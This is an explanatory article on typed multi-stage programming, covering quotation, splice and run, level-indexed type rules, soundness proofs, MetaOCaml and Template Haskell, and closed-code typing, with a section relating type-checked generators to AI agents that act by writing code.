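# Typed multi-stage programming as a way to constrain generated code

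## Programs that write programs

In multi-stage programming, one program (the generator) builds another (the generated code) and can then run it. Each phase of execution is a stage, or level, and code generated at one stage runs at a later one. Programmers worked this way long before the style had a name. *Multi-Stage Programming* (Taha, 1999), the doctoral thesis behind much of the theory, uses Yacc as an example. Yacc reads the grammar of a language and writes a C program that can analyse text in that language. A compiler then translates the C program, and a user runs it. A mistake made during generation may stay hidden until the user runs the program.

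In a typed multi-stage language, a type checker examines a program generator before it runs and accepts it only if every program it can produce is free of a known class of errors. In their paper *Multi-Stage Programming*, Taha, Benaissa and Sheard wrote that this check is needed because program-generating systems execute code "never inspected by human eyes". AI systems that act by writing and running code now raise the same worry.

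### Gluing strings together

The obvious way to generate code is to treat it as text. scala-lms' *Generative Programming Basics*, a tutorial for a code-generation library in the language Scala, does this with a function that raises b to the power n by repeated multiplication. In simplified notation, where + joins strings, the generator is:

```
power(b, n) = if n == 0 then "1.0"
              else "(" + b + " * " + power(b, n-1) + ")"
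```

The call `power("x", 4)` returns the text `(x * (x * (x * (x * 1.0))))`, which is correct code. Now suppose the programmer makes two slips in the last line, leaving out the opening parenthesis and typing b inside the quotation marks:

```
              else "b * " + power(b, n-1) + ")"
```

The same call now returns `b * b * b * b * 1.0))))`. A compiler cannot parse this text (work out its structure) because four closing parentheses are unmatched. The generator's language gives no warning. Taha (2004) notes in *A Gentle Introduction to Multi-stage Programming* that `"f (,y)"` and `"f (x,y)"` are both valid strings, so a type checker that checks only that they are strings accepts both.

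Generated text sometimes parses with the wrong structure. In *Quasiquotation in Lisp*, a talk printed in Danvy (1999), *ACM SIGPLAN Workshop on Partial Evaluation and Semantics-Based Program Manipulation*, Alan Bawden describes a C program that inserts an array's name in front of `[i]`. If the name is `*x`, C parses the result as `*(x[i])`, though the programmer presumably meant `(*x)[i]`. People who generate C this way learn to put parentheses around everything.

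The power generator is still wrong after its parentheses are fixed, because its output refers to b instead of x. If no variable named b exists where the code is inserted, the compiler reports an undefined variable. If one does exist, the code compiles but multiplies the wrong number, which is worse. This second error is called variable capture, and it can happen even when the programmer has made no visible mistake. Taha's thesis describes a generator that takes an arithmetic expression and returns a function adding that expression to its argument. From `y+z` it makes `fun x → x + (y+z)`, as intended. From `y+x` it makes `fun x → x + (y+x)`, where the x from the input expression now refers to the function's own argument.

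Text can also parse and use every name correctly but still contain a type error. The thesis gives the example `(a,b) (c,d)`, which applies one pair to another as though the first were a function. The power generator also produces a type error if someone passes it the text `"hello"` for `b`, because the output then multiplies that string by 1.0.

A partial remedy is to build the program's syntax tree, a data structure with one node for each construct, and produce the text later. Every tree then corresponds to code that parses. But in an ordinary language all such trees have the same type, whether the code would produce a number, a pair or nothing sensible, so the generated code can still contain type errors. The programmer also still has to prevent name clashes.

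### Quotation, splice and run

Multi-stage languages generate and run code with three constructs, whose syntax varies by language. Quotation, ⟨e⟩, keeps the expression e as a piece of code without evaluating it. The expression 1+2 evaluates to 3, while ⟨1+2⟩ is already a value, the code 1+2. Splice, $e, may appear only inside a quotation. It evaluates e immediately and inserts the result, which must be a piece of code, into the surrounding quotation. If a is ⟨1+2⟩, then ⟨$a * $a⟩ is ⟨(1+2) * (1+2)⟩. The last construct, run, executes a piece of code built earlier, and here it gives 9. Pasting the strings together would have given `1+2*1+2`, which is 5. *Stream Fusion, to Completeness* (2016) describes the approach as a principled version of the familiar code template.

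The standard example is a staged version of the power function. This is a slightly simplified form of the one in Murase and Igarashi (2026), *Refined² Environment Classifiers*:

```
let spow n =
  ⟨fun x → $(let rec loop m =
               if m == 0 then ⟨1⟩
               else ⟨x * $(loop (m-1))⟩
             in loop n)⟩
```

Here `fun x → …` is the function that takes `x` and returns whatever follows the arrow, and `let rec` defines `loop`, a function that may call itself. The outer quotation supplies the header of the function to be generated. The splice inside it returns to the present stage, so `loop n` runs while the generator runs. The variable `x` stands for an argument that has not been supplied yet, so the generator can place the name `x` in the code it builds but cannot inspect its value.

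For n = 3 the generator calls loop 3, which needs loop 2, which needs loop 1, which needs loop 0. The results come back in the opposite order, and at each step a splice meets a quotation and the two cancel, since $⟨e⟩ is just e:

```
loop 0  =  ⟨1⟩
loop 1  =  ⟨x * $⟨1⟩⟩              =  ⟨x * 1⟩
loop 2  =  ⟨x * $⟨x * 1⟩⟩          =  ⟨x * (x * 1)⟩
loop 3  =  ⟨x * $⟨x * (x * 1)⟩⟩    =  ⟨x * (x * (x * 1))⟩

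spow 3  =  ⟨fun x → x * (x * (x * 1))⟩
```

Then `run (spow 3)` is an ordinary function, and applying it to 2 computes 2 * (2 * (2 * 1)), which is 8. The generated code contains no loop, test for zero or reference to n, because the looping and testing happened during generation. The multiplications remain because quoted code stays as written until it runs. In *MetaOCaml Theory and Implementation*, Kiselyov (2023) gives the example of a quoted 4 * 5, which remains 4 * 5 in the generated code. The simple definition leaves a multiplication by 1, which Murase and Igarashi's own version avoids with an extra case that returns ⟨x⟩ when m is 1.

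When a generator produces `fun x → …` several times, the multi-stage system more or less automatically gives each x a fresh name. Taha's tutorial has a recursive generator that nests three such functions, and MetaOCaml, a staged extension of OCaml, prints their variables as x_1, x_2 and x_3. The generated code returns 7, as the program does without staging. If all three variables were named x, every use would refer to the innermost one and the result would be 4.

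### Types, scope and soundness

A type describes the kind of value an expression yields, such as int for whole numbers, string for text, or int → int for a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects combinations that cannot work, such as 1 + "Hello". Staged languages add code types. Code that yields a whole number when run has type ⟨int⟩, which differs from int, so 1 + ⟨5⟩ is an error. *A Dependently Typed Multi-Stage Calculus* (2019) gives the example of a generator that takes code c and returns code for c + c. Its type is ⟨int⟩ → ⟨int⟩, so the checker rejects any program that applies it to ⟨"Hello"⟩.

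The power generator, spow, has the type int → ⟨int → int⟩, which means it takes a whole number and returns code for a function on whole numbers. Taha and Sheard's *Multi-Stage Programming with Explicit Annotations*, which introduced the language MetaML, stresses that type checking happens once, before the first stage. A single check of spow therefore covers spow 3, spow 10 and calls with any other exponent.

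Scope is the region of a program in which a name has a meaning. In `fun x → x * 1`, the scope of x is the part after the arrow. Generators complicate scope because they handle open code, which is code such as ⟨x⟩ that mentions a variable bound outside itself. An open fragment can have a valid code type and still be impossible to run by itself, as in ⟨fun x → $(run ⟨x⟩)⟩, where run needs the value of x before x has one. Simple code types do not catch this error, and run gave designers of type systems more trouble than any other construct.

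Type soundness justifies relying on a type checker. It is a theorem about a whole language: a program the checker accepts never runs into the errors that the types rule out. Taha and colleagues prove it for a small core of MetaML by showing that each step of evaluation turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program, and that no faulty program is well-typed. A well-typed program therefore never reaches a fault, and it either produces a value or runs forever. Their list of faults includes the usual ones, such as treating a number as a function, and some that occur only in staged programs, such as running something that is not code or using a variable at an earlier stage than the one that binds it. The theorem does not guarantee that the answer is the one the programmer wanted.

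### Why people write generators, and when the code appears

The main reason to write programs that generate programs is speed. A general function repeats the work of handling its general inputs on every call, but a generator can do that work once. Fixing some inputs early and generating code for the rest is called specialisation. Taha's tutorial measures the slowdown from interpreting a toy language. The factorial function runs about 20 times slower through the interpreter than when written directly in OCaml, mainly because the interpreter repeatedly traverses the program's syntax tree. Adding quotations and splices turns the interpreter into a generator, and its output for factorial is the code a programmer would have written by hand. Kiselyov's *MetaOCaml lives on* lists numeric algorithms, kernels for the fast Fourier transform and compilers for image-processing languages among the uses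 of MetaOCaml.

Generating code also takes time, so the gain depends on how often the generated code runs. Taha's thesis compares solving an equation symbolically, once, with solving it numerically at each of a thousand points on a graph. The symbolic method can be faster overall even if it takes 100 times as long as one numerical solution. Taha and Sheard also give two reasons for generating code that are unrelated to speed. An expert can capture a routine programming task in a generator, and people have fewer chances to introduce mistakes into code they don't edit by hand.

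Xie, White and colleagues (2023), in *MacoCaml*, sort languages into two families by when the generator runs. Compile-time generation happens while the compiler is translating the program, and the generated code becomes part of the compiled program. It can use only what the programmer knew beforehand. MacoCaml, an extension of OCaml, works this way, and its keyword `macro` marks the definitions that the compiler may evaluate, as *Safe and efficient generic functions with MacoCaml* explains. Run-time generation happens while the program is running, so the program can specialise code to an exponent that a user has just typed, then use `run` to compile and execute the result. The finished program therefore needs access to a compiler. A run-time system can also write its code to a file for later use, which Murase and Igarashi call offline generation.

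### Where the languages came from

Lisp programmers had the template idea first. Lisp represents programs as nested lists, and its quasi-quotation lets a programmer write a list with holes in it, using a backquote and commas. According to Bawden, programmers had used quasi-quotation for many years before it became an official feature of a Lisp dialect, twenty years after Lisp was invented. Quasi-quotation gives no guarantee about types. Typed multi-stage programming began with partial evaluation, the automatic specialisation of programs. Researchers in that field, including Nielson and Nielson, devised two-level languages, which mark each part of a program as belonging to now or later. MetaML gave such marks to ordinary programmers, allowed any number of levels and added run. Taha's thesis describes a multi-stage language as a multi-level language plus run. In slides, Xie (2022) dates MetaML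 to 1997, Template Haskell (Haskell's compile-time system) to 2002 and MetaOCaml to 2003. The original MetaOCaml fell behind new releases of OCaml for lack of resources, and Kiselyov rebuilt it as BER MetaOCaml. Typed Template Haskell, the variant that gives quotations code types, received a formal specification in January 2022. Murase and Igarashi count both Scala 3 and MetaOCaml as real languages built on the MetaML model. The unlimited number of stages has mattered less than its inventors may have hoped. Kiselyov finds hardly any realistic program that needs more than one future stage, and in 2023 he asked his readers whether the feature was worth keeping.

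### Agents that act by writing code

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a company's database, that it can use to carry out a task. Most commonly, the model produces a tool call, a small structured record (usually in JSON) that names one function and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model. A code-writing agent instead produces code, which the software executes. *RubricRefine* (2026) explains that this code can call tools, branch on the values they return, keep intermediate results and compute with them before it gives an answer.

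Suppose a user wants the total of forty suppliers' invoices. With tool calls, the model requests the invoices singly or in batches, and every reply passes back through the model. A code-writing agent can produce a ten-line program that fetches all forty, adds them up and returns one number. The idea grew out of PAL and Program-of-Thoughts, systems in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces the line from there to CodeAct (2024), which made Python the format for an agent's actions in general. In CodeAct's experiments, code did better than JSON calls on tasks with several tools, mostly where calls could run in parallel or feed into one another. Anthropic and Cloudflare have since reported large savings in the text their models must process, though these are the companies' own accounts and concern calls to outside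 services.

Practice has moved more slowly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026) still calls JSON the dominant interface in deployed systems, describes Cloudflare's code-execution interface as experimental, and notes that nobody had compared the two on a standard benchmark across several model families before its own tests. Code also carries more risk, because a fixed list of functions limits what an agent can do. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that code allows richer control flow but can fail at run time and is difficult to sandbox, that is, to confine so that it cannot do damage. The possible damage depends on what the code controls, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists robots and graphical interfaces among the things agents now operate through code.

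Like spow, a code-writing agent generates programs. This counts as run-time generation, because the agent writes each program during a task and runs it immediately. It produces the program as text, which can contain a missing parenthesis, a misnamed variable or a string where a number should be. The type int → ⟨int → int⟩ guarantees that every program spow generates is a function from int to int, and the type checker establishes this by reading the generator. A type checker cannot read a language model in the same way, because the model is a large array of numbers. This leaves open whether a type written before the model produces any code can still constrain what the agent writes.

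## Typing code before it exists

A type checker accepts the function `fun x → x + x` at type int → int by assuming only that x is some whole number and checking the body once, so the result holds for every whole number. It checks a generator the same way, assuming that n is some whole number, or that c is some piece of code of type ⟨int⟩. Because a generator mixes expressions that run now with expressions that run later, the checker must also keep track of which are which.

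### A typing judgment with levels

A typing judgment is a statement that the checker can establish about an expression. In a staged language it has this form:

```
Γ ⊢ₙ e : t
```

This is read "under the variables in Γ, at level n, e has type t". Γ (the Greek letter gamma) lists the variables in scope, each with its type and the level at which the program binds it. *An Idealized MetaML* (Moggi, Taha and colleagues, 1999) defines the level of an expression as the number of quotations around it minus the number of splices. Anything outside all quotations is at level 0 and runs now, while anything inside one quotation is at level 1 and runs when the generated code runs.

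A handful of rules determine which judgments hold:

```
number        Γ ⊢ₙ 1 : int              (and so for every whole number)
variable      Γ ⊢ₙ x : t                if Γ lists x : t at level m, and m ≤ n
function      Γ ⊢ₙ fun x → e : s → t    if Γ, with x : s at level n added, ⊢ₙ e : t
application   Γ ⊢ₙ f e : t              if Γ ⊢ₙ f : s → t  and  Γ ⊢ₙ e : s
quotation     Γ ⊢ₙ ⟨e⟩ : ⟨t⟩            if Γ ⊢ₙ₊₁ e : t
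splice        Γ ⊢ₙ₊₁ $e : t             if Γ ⊢ₙ e : ⟨t⟩
```

A program that binds x at level m may use x at level m or any later level, but not at an earlier one. A function has type s → t at the current level if its body has type t at that level, assuming its argument x has type s there. Applying a function of type s → t to an argument of type s gives a result of type t. The function and application rules are the ordinary ones, with everything in each rule at the same level.

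The quotation rule is: if e has type t at the next level up, then ⟨e⟩ has type ⟨t⟩ at this level. The splice rule goes the other way. If e has type ⟨t⟩ at this level, then $e has type t at the next level up. Since levels start at 0, no rule gives a type to a splice that stands outside every quotation. (Compile-time systems do allow one there. They count it as level −1, and the compiler evaluates it.)

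Taha insists in his thesis that the level belongs to the judgment, not to the type. Inside ⟨fun x → x * 1⟩, the variable x has type int, as it would in unquoted code, and only the level records that its value will arrive later. Most of a language's typing rules therefore stay the same when staging is added, which Kiselyov calls good news for anyone adding staging to an existing compiler.

The condition m ≤ n in the variable rule catches an error that exists only in staged programs. Taha and Sheard give this example, here in simplified notation:

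```
fun a → ⟨fun b → $(a + b)⟩
```

The program binds b at level 1, but the splice returns to level 0, where a + b would have to run before b has a value. The rule requires 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so the checker rejects the program. It would reject the program anyway, since a + b yields a number where the splice needs code. Passing ⟨b⟩ to a function inside the splice is fine, because the quotation puts this use of b back at level 1. The generator can then handle b as a name without needing its value.

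Cross-stage persistence is the use in generated code of a value that the generator already has, as with `a` in `fun a → ⟨a + 1⟩`. MetaML and MetaOCaml allow it for values of any type. Typed Template Haskell runs its generators inside the compiler, whose memory is gone by the time the finished program runs. *A Specification for Typed Template Haskell* (Pickering, Löh and Wu, 2021) therefore starts from a stricter rule, that a program may use a variable only at the level that binds it, and then lists the exceptions. A program may refer to a top-level definition from another module at any level, because that definition will still exist later. It may also copy a value into the generated code if the value's type supports copying, as number and string types do but function types do not.

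### Checking the power generator

Here again is the generator for powers, with its lines numbered:

```
1   let spow n =
2     ⟨fun x →
3        $(let rec loop m =
4             if m == 0 then ⟨1⟩
5             else ⟨x * $(loop (m-1))⟩
6           in loop n)⟩
```

When the checker reaches lines 4 and 5, Γ holds four variables besides the built-in operations. Both n and m have type int at level 0. The variable x has type int at level 1, because line 2 binds it inside a quotation. The function loop has type int → ⟨int⟩ at level 0, because the splice on line 3 cancels the quotation on line 2. The programmer wrote none of these types. The checker infers them from how the program uses each variable, but a reader following the derivation can treat them as guesses that the remaining steps confirm.

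| Expression | Level | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | 1 | int | number |
| `⟨1⟩` | 0 | ⟨int⟩ | quotation |
| `loop (m-1)` | 0 | ⟨int⟩ | application |
| `$(loop (m-1))` | 1 | int | splice |
| `x` | 1 | int | variable, since 1 ≤ 1 |
| `x * $(loop (m-1))` | 1 | int | application of `*` |
| `⟨x * $(loop (m-1))⟩` | 0 | ⟨int⟩ | quotation |
| `if m == 0 then … else …` | 0 | ⟨int⟩ | both branches agree |
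| `loop n` | 0 | ⟨int⟩ | application |
| `$(let rec … in loop n)` | 1 | int | splice |
| `fun x → $(…)` | 1 | int → int | function |
| `⟨fun x → $(…)⟩` | 0 | ⟨int → int⟩ | quotation |
| `spow` | 0 | int → ⟨int → int⟩ | function |

The row for the conditional shows that the body of loop turns an int into an ⟨int⟩, as guessed. The multiplication sign is a small example of cross-stage persistence, because the standard library defines it at level 0 and line 5 uses it at level 1. Moggi and colleagues print a session in which MetaML infers the same type, int → ⟨int → int⟩, for this generator.

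No row of the table depends on the value of n. The checker did not call loop, and it used loop's type to check the recursive call on line 5, so it did the same amount of work as it would for a generator with no recursion.

Suppose the programmer writes ⟨true⟩ instead of ⟨1⟩ on line 4. At level 1, true has type bool, so ⟨true⟩ has type ⟨bool⟩ at level 0. The other branch still has type ⟨int⟩, because it multiplies. The two branches of a conditional must have the same type, so the checker reports an error on lines 4 and 5 before spow is called or any code is generated.

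Without the check, `spow 3` would have returned `fun x → x * (x * (x * true))`, which multiplies a number by a truth value. The call `spow 0` would have returned `fun x → true`, which is well typed but has type `int → bool`, and every caller of `spow` expects `int → int`.

### Why the generated code is well-typed

The guarantee for generators follows from type soundness, which Moggi and colleagues prove for a language richer than the core MetaML of Taha's thesis. For a generator, this means that if e has type ⟨t⟩ and evaluating e finishes without error, the result is a quotation ⟨v⟩, where v is a program of type t.

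Each step of evaluation has to preserve the level of an expression as well as its type. Staging adds a step in which a spliced quotation, $⟨e⟩, becomes e. Suppose $⟨e⟩ has type t at level 1. By the splice rule, ⟨e⟩ must have type ⟨t⟩ at level 0. Only the quotation rule gives a quotation that type, and it requires e to have type t at level 1. So e has the same type and level as the expression it replaces, and the code around it remains well-typed. In the power generator, for example, ⟨x * $⟨1⟩⟩ becomes ⟨x * 1⟩, where both $⟨1⟩ and 1 have type int at level 1.

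Function calls need a separate lemma. When the generator calls loop with 3, evaluation replaces m with 3 throughout the body of loop. By the substitution lemma, replacing a variable with an expression of the same type and level does not change the type of the whole expression. Each unfolding of the body therefore preserves the type ⟨int⟩, however many times a call unfolds it. The full proof checks each evaluation rule, and most of the other cases are routine.

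In ordinary languages, evaluation normally deals only with expressions whose variables all have values. But spow builds ⟨x * 1⟩ while x is still free, so the theorem has to cover open code. It allows free variables at level 1 or above and forbids them at level 0, where evaluation would need their values. Taha adds an error result to the evaluation rules to represent faults, then proves that a well-typed program never produces it. He warns that the rule for a bare variable at level 0 is very easy to leave out. Without it, one can "prove" false type-safety theorems.

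The last step is to show that if ⟨v⟩ is code of type ⟨t⟩, then v is a program of type t. The generated code v is inside a quotation, at level 1, while a program that someone compiles and runs is at level 0. Taha proves that v keeps its type when all of it moves down a level, because finished code has no splices left to evaluate at level 1. The generator's output is therefore a well-typed ordinary program.

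The theorem does not guarantee that a generator finishes. For example, `spow (-1)` counts down from −1 and never reaches 0, so it yields no code and its type is vacuously correct. Side effects in the generator, such as storing a code fragment in a mutable variable, can break the theorem's guarantee for variables. Whether a fragment of open code is safe to run is a separate question.

Within those conditions the theorem covers every input, and so an unlimited supply of different programs. The inputs can be code or other generators as well as numbers. Kiselyov's first example is a function called eta:

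```
let eta f = ⟨fun x → $(f ⟨x⟩)⟩        eta : (⟨a⟩ → ⟨b⟩) → ⟨a → b⟩
```

The argument f of eta is a function from code to code, with a type of the form ⟨a⟩ → ⟨b⟩, where a and b stand for any types. Applied to `fun z → ⟨4 * 5 * $z⟩`, eta returns code for `fun x → 4 * 5 * x`. The checker accepts eta without seeing any argument. If someone later writes a new f of this form in a different file, the code that eta builds from it will also be well-typed, and eta doesn't need to be checked again.

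### Checking each output instead

The alternative is to let the generator produce any code and type-check each result before using it. *Modelling homogeneous generative meta-programming* (2016) describes a small language that works this way. All pieces of code have the single type Code, whatever they compute, and the language interleaves type checking with evaluation so that it checks all generated code before running it. This is also safe, in the sense that ill-typed code never runs.

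The two methods differ in when a mistake comes to light and who has to deal with it. With output checking, a faulty generator looks fine until some input makes it produce faulty code. Lutteroth, Draheim and Weber (2011) observe that a generator may work most of the time and fail for a few rare parameters. Suppose a version of spow has a special case for exponents above 1,000, and that case contains the ⟨true⟩ mistake. Tests with exponents up to 20 would pass. With run-time generation, the error would appear when a user typed 1,001, and the message would be about code that nobody wrote. The level-indexed rules reject this version before it runs, since the checker covers the special case along with everything else. Chen and Xi (2005) say in *Meta-programming through typeful code representation* that errors in programs that handle other programs are generally harder to locate and fix than errors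 in ordinary ones. Output checking also has to be repeated for each new piece of code, whereas Taha, in the abstract of his tutorial, presents not having to check code after generation as a benefit of typed staging.

Checking outputs allows some generators that the staged rules reject, such as one that returns ⟨true⟩ for some inputs and ⟨1⟩ for others, as long as each result is well-typed where it is used. The staged rules also reject a generator with a faulty branch that no input can reach, because the checker does not work out which branches will run. For agents that write code, the more important advantage is that an output check needs only the output, so it also works when the generator is a language model.

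### How MetaOCaml turns quotations into function calls

A compiler for a staged language has to translate quotations into something that can run. MetaOCaml replaces them with calls to functions that build syntax trees. In Kiselyov's account, the main ones are these:

| Function | Type | What it builds |
|---|---|---|
| `lift` | t → ⟨t⟩ | code for a known value, such as the number 1 |
| `mkid` | string → ⟨t⟩ | code that refers to an existing name |
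| `mka` | ⟨s → t⟩ → ⟨s⟩ → ⟨t⟩ | code that applies a function to an argument |
| `mkl` | (⟨s⟩ → ⟨t⟩) → ⟨s → t⟩ | code for a new function |

Under this translation the power generator becomes:

```
let spow n =
  mkl (fun x →
    let rec loop m =
      if m == 0 then lift 1
      else mka (mka (mkid "*") x) (loop (m-1))
    in loop n)
```

The quotations and splices are gone. A quoted function is now an ordinary function that runs at the present stage and takes and returns code. The variable x, which had type int at level 1, now has type ⟨int⟩ at the present stage. When spow runs, `mkl` picks a fresh name such as x_1, passes the code for that name to its argument, and wraps the result in `fun x_1 → …`. MetaOCaml's automatic renaming happens in this step.

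The translated program is plain OCaml, so OCaml's typing rules apply to it. In the faulty version, `lift true` has type ⟨bool⟩ and the other branch has type ⟨int⟩, which is an ordinary type mismatch. *Generating Code with Polymorphic let* (2017) uses the fact that type errors in quoted code reappear as OCaml type errors in the translated expression. This argument depends on the tree-building functions themselves producing well-typed code. The type of `mkid` alone would let it turn any string into code of any type, but MetaOCaml inserts a call to it only where the variable rule has already found the name in Γ and looked up its type.

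Older versions of MetaOCaml type-checked the whole program, then removed the quotations in a second pass. Since version N114, released in May 2023, the checker has translated quotations as it type-checks. It keeps the current level in a variable and marks each variable in the program with the level at which it is bound. The rest of the OCaml compiler receives an ordinary typed syntax tree, and the scheme adds no overhead to programs without quotations. Kiselyov proves that OCaml's ordinary typing rules give the translated program the same type that the staged rules gave the original. He then copied the scheme's rules into OCaml almost literally, and the result passed MetaOCaml's test suite on the first attempt.

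### Typed and untyped Template Haskell

The Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC) supports both kinds of checking. In the original, untyped Template Haskell, every quoted expression is a syntax tree of type Exp, whatever the expression computes. GHC runs the generator during compilation, inserts the generated code into the program and type-checks that code from scratch.

Simon Peyton Jones's *New directions for Template Haskell* (simonpj, 2010) illustrates the weakness with qnot, a generator that takes code x and returns code for `not x`. If someone passes it ⟨"hello"⟩, it runs without error and returns `not "hello"`, and GHC then reports an error in an expression the user never wrote. A worse variant uses x as a truth value in one place and as a list in another. GHC accepts this definition even though no argument could make its output well-typed, so only its callers see the errors.

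Template Haskell's designers deliberately let generators produce ill-typed code, because giving types to quotations limits what a generator can express. This was acceptable because Template Haskell does all its splicing at compile time, so an ill-typed result stops compilation before the program reaches a user. MetaML generates code while a program is running, so the same choice there would expose users to the failure. Compile-time generation can still provide the stronger guarantee. Xie and colleagues prove that well-typed programs always generate well-typed programs in MacoCaml, which, like Template Haskell, expands its macros during type checking.

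Peyton Jones proposed that GHC stop type-checking untyped quotations and add a separate, typed kind modelled on MetaML's. Checking the untyped ones had become awkward because they could contain spliced types, and the checker cannot test a function against a type that does not exist until the generator runs. Geoffrey Mainland implemented the typed kind in 2013. Its code type includes the type of the quoted expression, as ⟨int⟩ does, so typed qnot has the type ⟨Bool⟩ → ⟨Bool⟩. GHC now reports the mistake at the call `qnot ⟨"hello"⟩`, before it splices anything. In *Staging with Class* (2022), Xie, Pickering and colleagues found that GHC's treatment of type classes, Haskell's overloading mechanism, broke type soundness, and they proved soundness for a formal model of the typed system.

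Typed quotations give up some of the expressiveness that the original designers wanted to keep. In Peyton Jones's design, a typed quotation is the only way to make typed code, and a program cannot take such code apart to inspect it. It can convert typed code to the untyped form, which discards the type. According to GHC's current manual, *Template Haskell*, typed quotations cover only expressions, while untyped ones also cover definitions, types and patterns. The manual's example `$(makeLenses ''User)` generates top-level definitions from a data type called User. A generator of that kind has to use the untyped system, and GHC checks the definitions only after the generator has produced them.

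## Which names generated code may use

Code is open if it contains a variable that has no value yet, such as x in the fragment ⟨x * 1⟩ that `spow` builds. Otherwise it is closed. A generator needs to build and combine open code freely, but `run` works only on closed code, so a staged language that has `run` needs a way to tell the two apart.

### Running code too early

Simple code types do not catch the error in this program, which runs ⟨x⟩ before x has a value:

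```
⟨fun x → $(run ⟨x⟩)⟩
```

The obvious typing rule for `run` is that if e has type ⟨t⟩, then `run e` has type t at the same level. This rule accepts the program. A splice needs code, so x itself has to stand for code, for example of type ⟨int⟩:

| Expression | Level | Type |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | ⟨int⟩ |
| `⟨x⟩` | 0 | ⟨⟨int⟩⟩ |
| `run ⟨x⟩` | 0 | ⟨int⟩ |
| `$(run ⟨x⟩)` | 1 | int |
| `⟨fun x → $(run ⟨x⟩)⟩` | 0 | ⟨⟨int⟩ → int⟩ |

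The problem is in the second row. The type ⟨⟨int⟩⟩ records only the type of the code's result. The closed code ⟨⟨5⟩⟩ has the same type as the code in that row and is safe to run, so a rule based only on the code type must accept both or reject both.

MetaML's type system looked at the variables in scope instead, by counting the `run` operations around each expression. Moggi and colleagues get the same effect more simply. Before checking the argument of `run`, their checker adds one to the level of every variable in Γ:

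```
run    Γ ⊢ₙ run e : t    if Γ⁺¹ ⊢ₙ e : ⟨t⟩
```

In the failing program, x moves from level 1 to level 2. The quotation ⟨x⟩ uses it at level 1, and 2 ≤ 1 is false, so the checker rejects the program. In `fun x → run ⟨x⟩`, x moves from level 0 to level 1, and ⟨x⟩ uses it at level 1, so the checker accepts the program. This is correct because x has a value by the time `run` executes ⟨x⟩.

The rule also rejects harmless programs. Moggi and colleagues build code for the cube of 2, name it `program`, and then write `run program`. The rule moves the variable `program` from level 0 to level 1, but `run` needs its value at level 0. The code is closed, but its type ⟨int⟩ does not record that. `run (spow 3)` fails in the same way if an earlier line defines `spow`. MetaML's implementation got around this with a special rule for top-level definitions, but Moggi and colleagues call that rule ad hoc.

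### Renaming keeps each variable with its binder

The automatic renaming in staged languages also prevents variable capture when a generator splices code under another binder. Murase and Igarashi illustrate it with this program:

```
⟨fun x → $(let y = ⟨x⟩ in ⟨fun x → $y⟩)⟩
```

The code ⟨x⟩ refers to the outer x, but the generator inserts it inside a second function whose argument is also called x. Copying it unchanged would give `fun x → fun x → x`, which returns its second argument instead of its first.

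With renaming, the generator picks a new name, x1, when it reaches the outer function, and records that x means x1. The quotation ⟨x⟩ becomes ⟨x1⟩. At the inner function, the generator picks another name, x2. The splice then inserts x1 unchanged, because it is finished code. The result is `fun x1 → fun x2 → x1`, which returns its first argument, as the programmer intended.

The same care is necessary when code runs under a different binding of the same name:

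```
let x = 1 in
let run_under_ten code = (let x = 10 in run code) in
run_under_ten ⟨x⟩
```

In Murase and Igarashi's language this gives 1, because ⟨x⟩ still refers to the x that was in scope where the programmer wrote it. Renaming dates back to MetaML, and in his thesis Taha credits it to Tim Sheard's original implementation.

Renaming cannot fix `⟨fun x → $(run ⟨x⟩)⟩`, because `x` already has the right binder. The error is that the code runs `⟨x⟩` before `x` has a value. Researchers have tried three main ways of catching this error with types.

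### A separate type for closed code

Most early typed staged languages took one of two approaches, according to *ML-Like Inference for Classifiers* (Calcagno, Moggi and Taha, 2004). Some treated all code as possibly open, and had quotation and splice but no `run`. Others treated all code as closed, so they could run it safely but could not build code around a variable that had no value yet.

Allowing only closed code makes the power generator much less useful. The fragment ⟨x * 1⟩ is open, so each step would have to return code for a complete function instead. For n = 2, the output would look something like this:

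```
fun z → z * ((fun y → y * ((fun x → 1) y)) z)
```

The loop is gone, but the output now has a chain of function calls that the original generator avoids.

Idealized MetaML, the language of Moggi and colleagues, has both kinds of type. Code of type ⟨t⟩ may be open, while [t] is the type of closed values that yield a t. Closed code for an integer has type [⟨int⟩]. The programmer makes a closed value with `box e`, listing any variables that e uses, each of which must have a closed type. Applying `unbox` turns a [t] back into a t.

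The difference between the types shows in which conversions the language allows:

| Conversion | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [t] → t | yes | a closed value is still a value |
| t → [t] | no | the value might be open code |
| t → ⟨t⟩ | yes | later code may use a value that exists now |
| ⟨t⟩ → t | no | the code might be open, so running it is unsafe |
| [t] → ⟨t⟩ | yes | closed code can go anywhere that open code can |
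| ⟨t⟩ → [t] | no | the code might be open |
| [⟨t⟩] → t | yes | closed code is safe to run |

The programmer would have to box ⟨x⟩ before running it in the failing program, but the rule for `box` forbids this because x belongs to a later stage and has no closed type. The harmless `run program` now works, as long as the programmer has made `program` a closed value.

This makes more work for programmers, who have to box the recursive function that builds the powers, then the generator that calls it, and then the code for the cube, listing the closed values each one uses. Because `box` delays evaluation, they also need the `build` operation to force the generator to finish. Without it, the code for the cube would still contain unevaluated splices. Moggi and colleagues concede that the syntax is more verbose than MetaML's.

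### Labelling code with its scope

Taha and Nielsen's *Environment Classifiers* (2003) proposes tracking during type checking which environment, or set of variables in scope, a piece of code comes from. The code's type includes a label for that environment, called an environment classifier. For example, `⟨int⟩^α` is the type of code that yields a whole number and may use variables bound under the label α.

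Tsukada and Igarashi (2010), in *A Logical Foundation for Environment Classifiers*, give a compact version of the rules. A level is now a sequence of labels, A, instead of a number:

```
quotation   Γ ⊢_A   ⟨e⟩^α : ⟨t⟩^α     if Γ ⊢_Aα e : t
splice      Γ ⊢_Aα  $e : t            if Γ ⊢_A e : ⟨t⟩^α
closing     Γ ⊢_A   (α)e : (α)t       if Γ ⊢_A e : t, and α occurs in neither Γ nor A
run         Γ ⊢_A   run e : (α)t      if Γ ⊢_A e : (α)⟨t⟩^α
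```

The quotation and splice rules work as before, except that entering a quotation adds a label to the sequence. A new closing rule gives code the type `(α)⟨t⟩^α` if no variable in Γ has the label α. Since `run` accepts only code of this type, the checker can decide whether code is safe to run by looking for a label.

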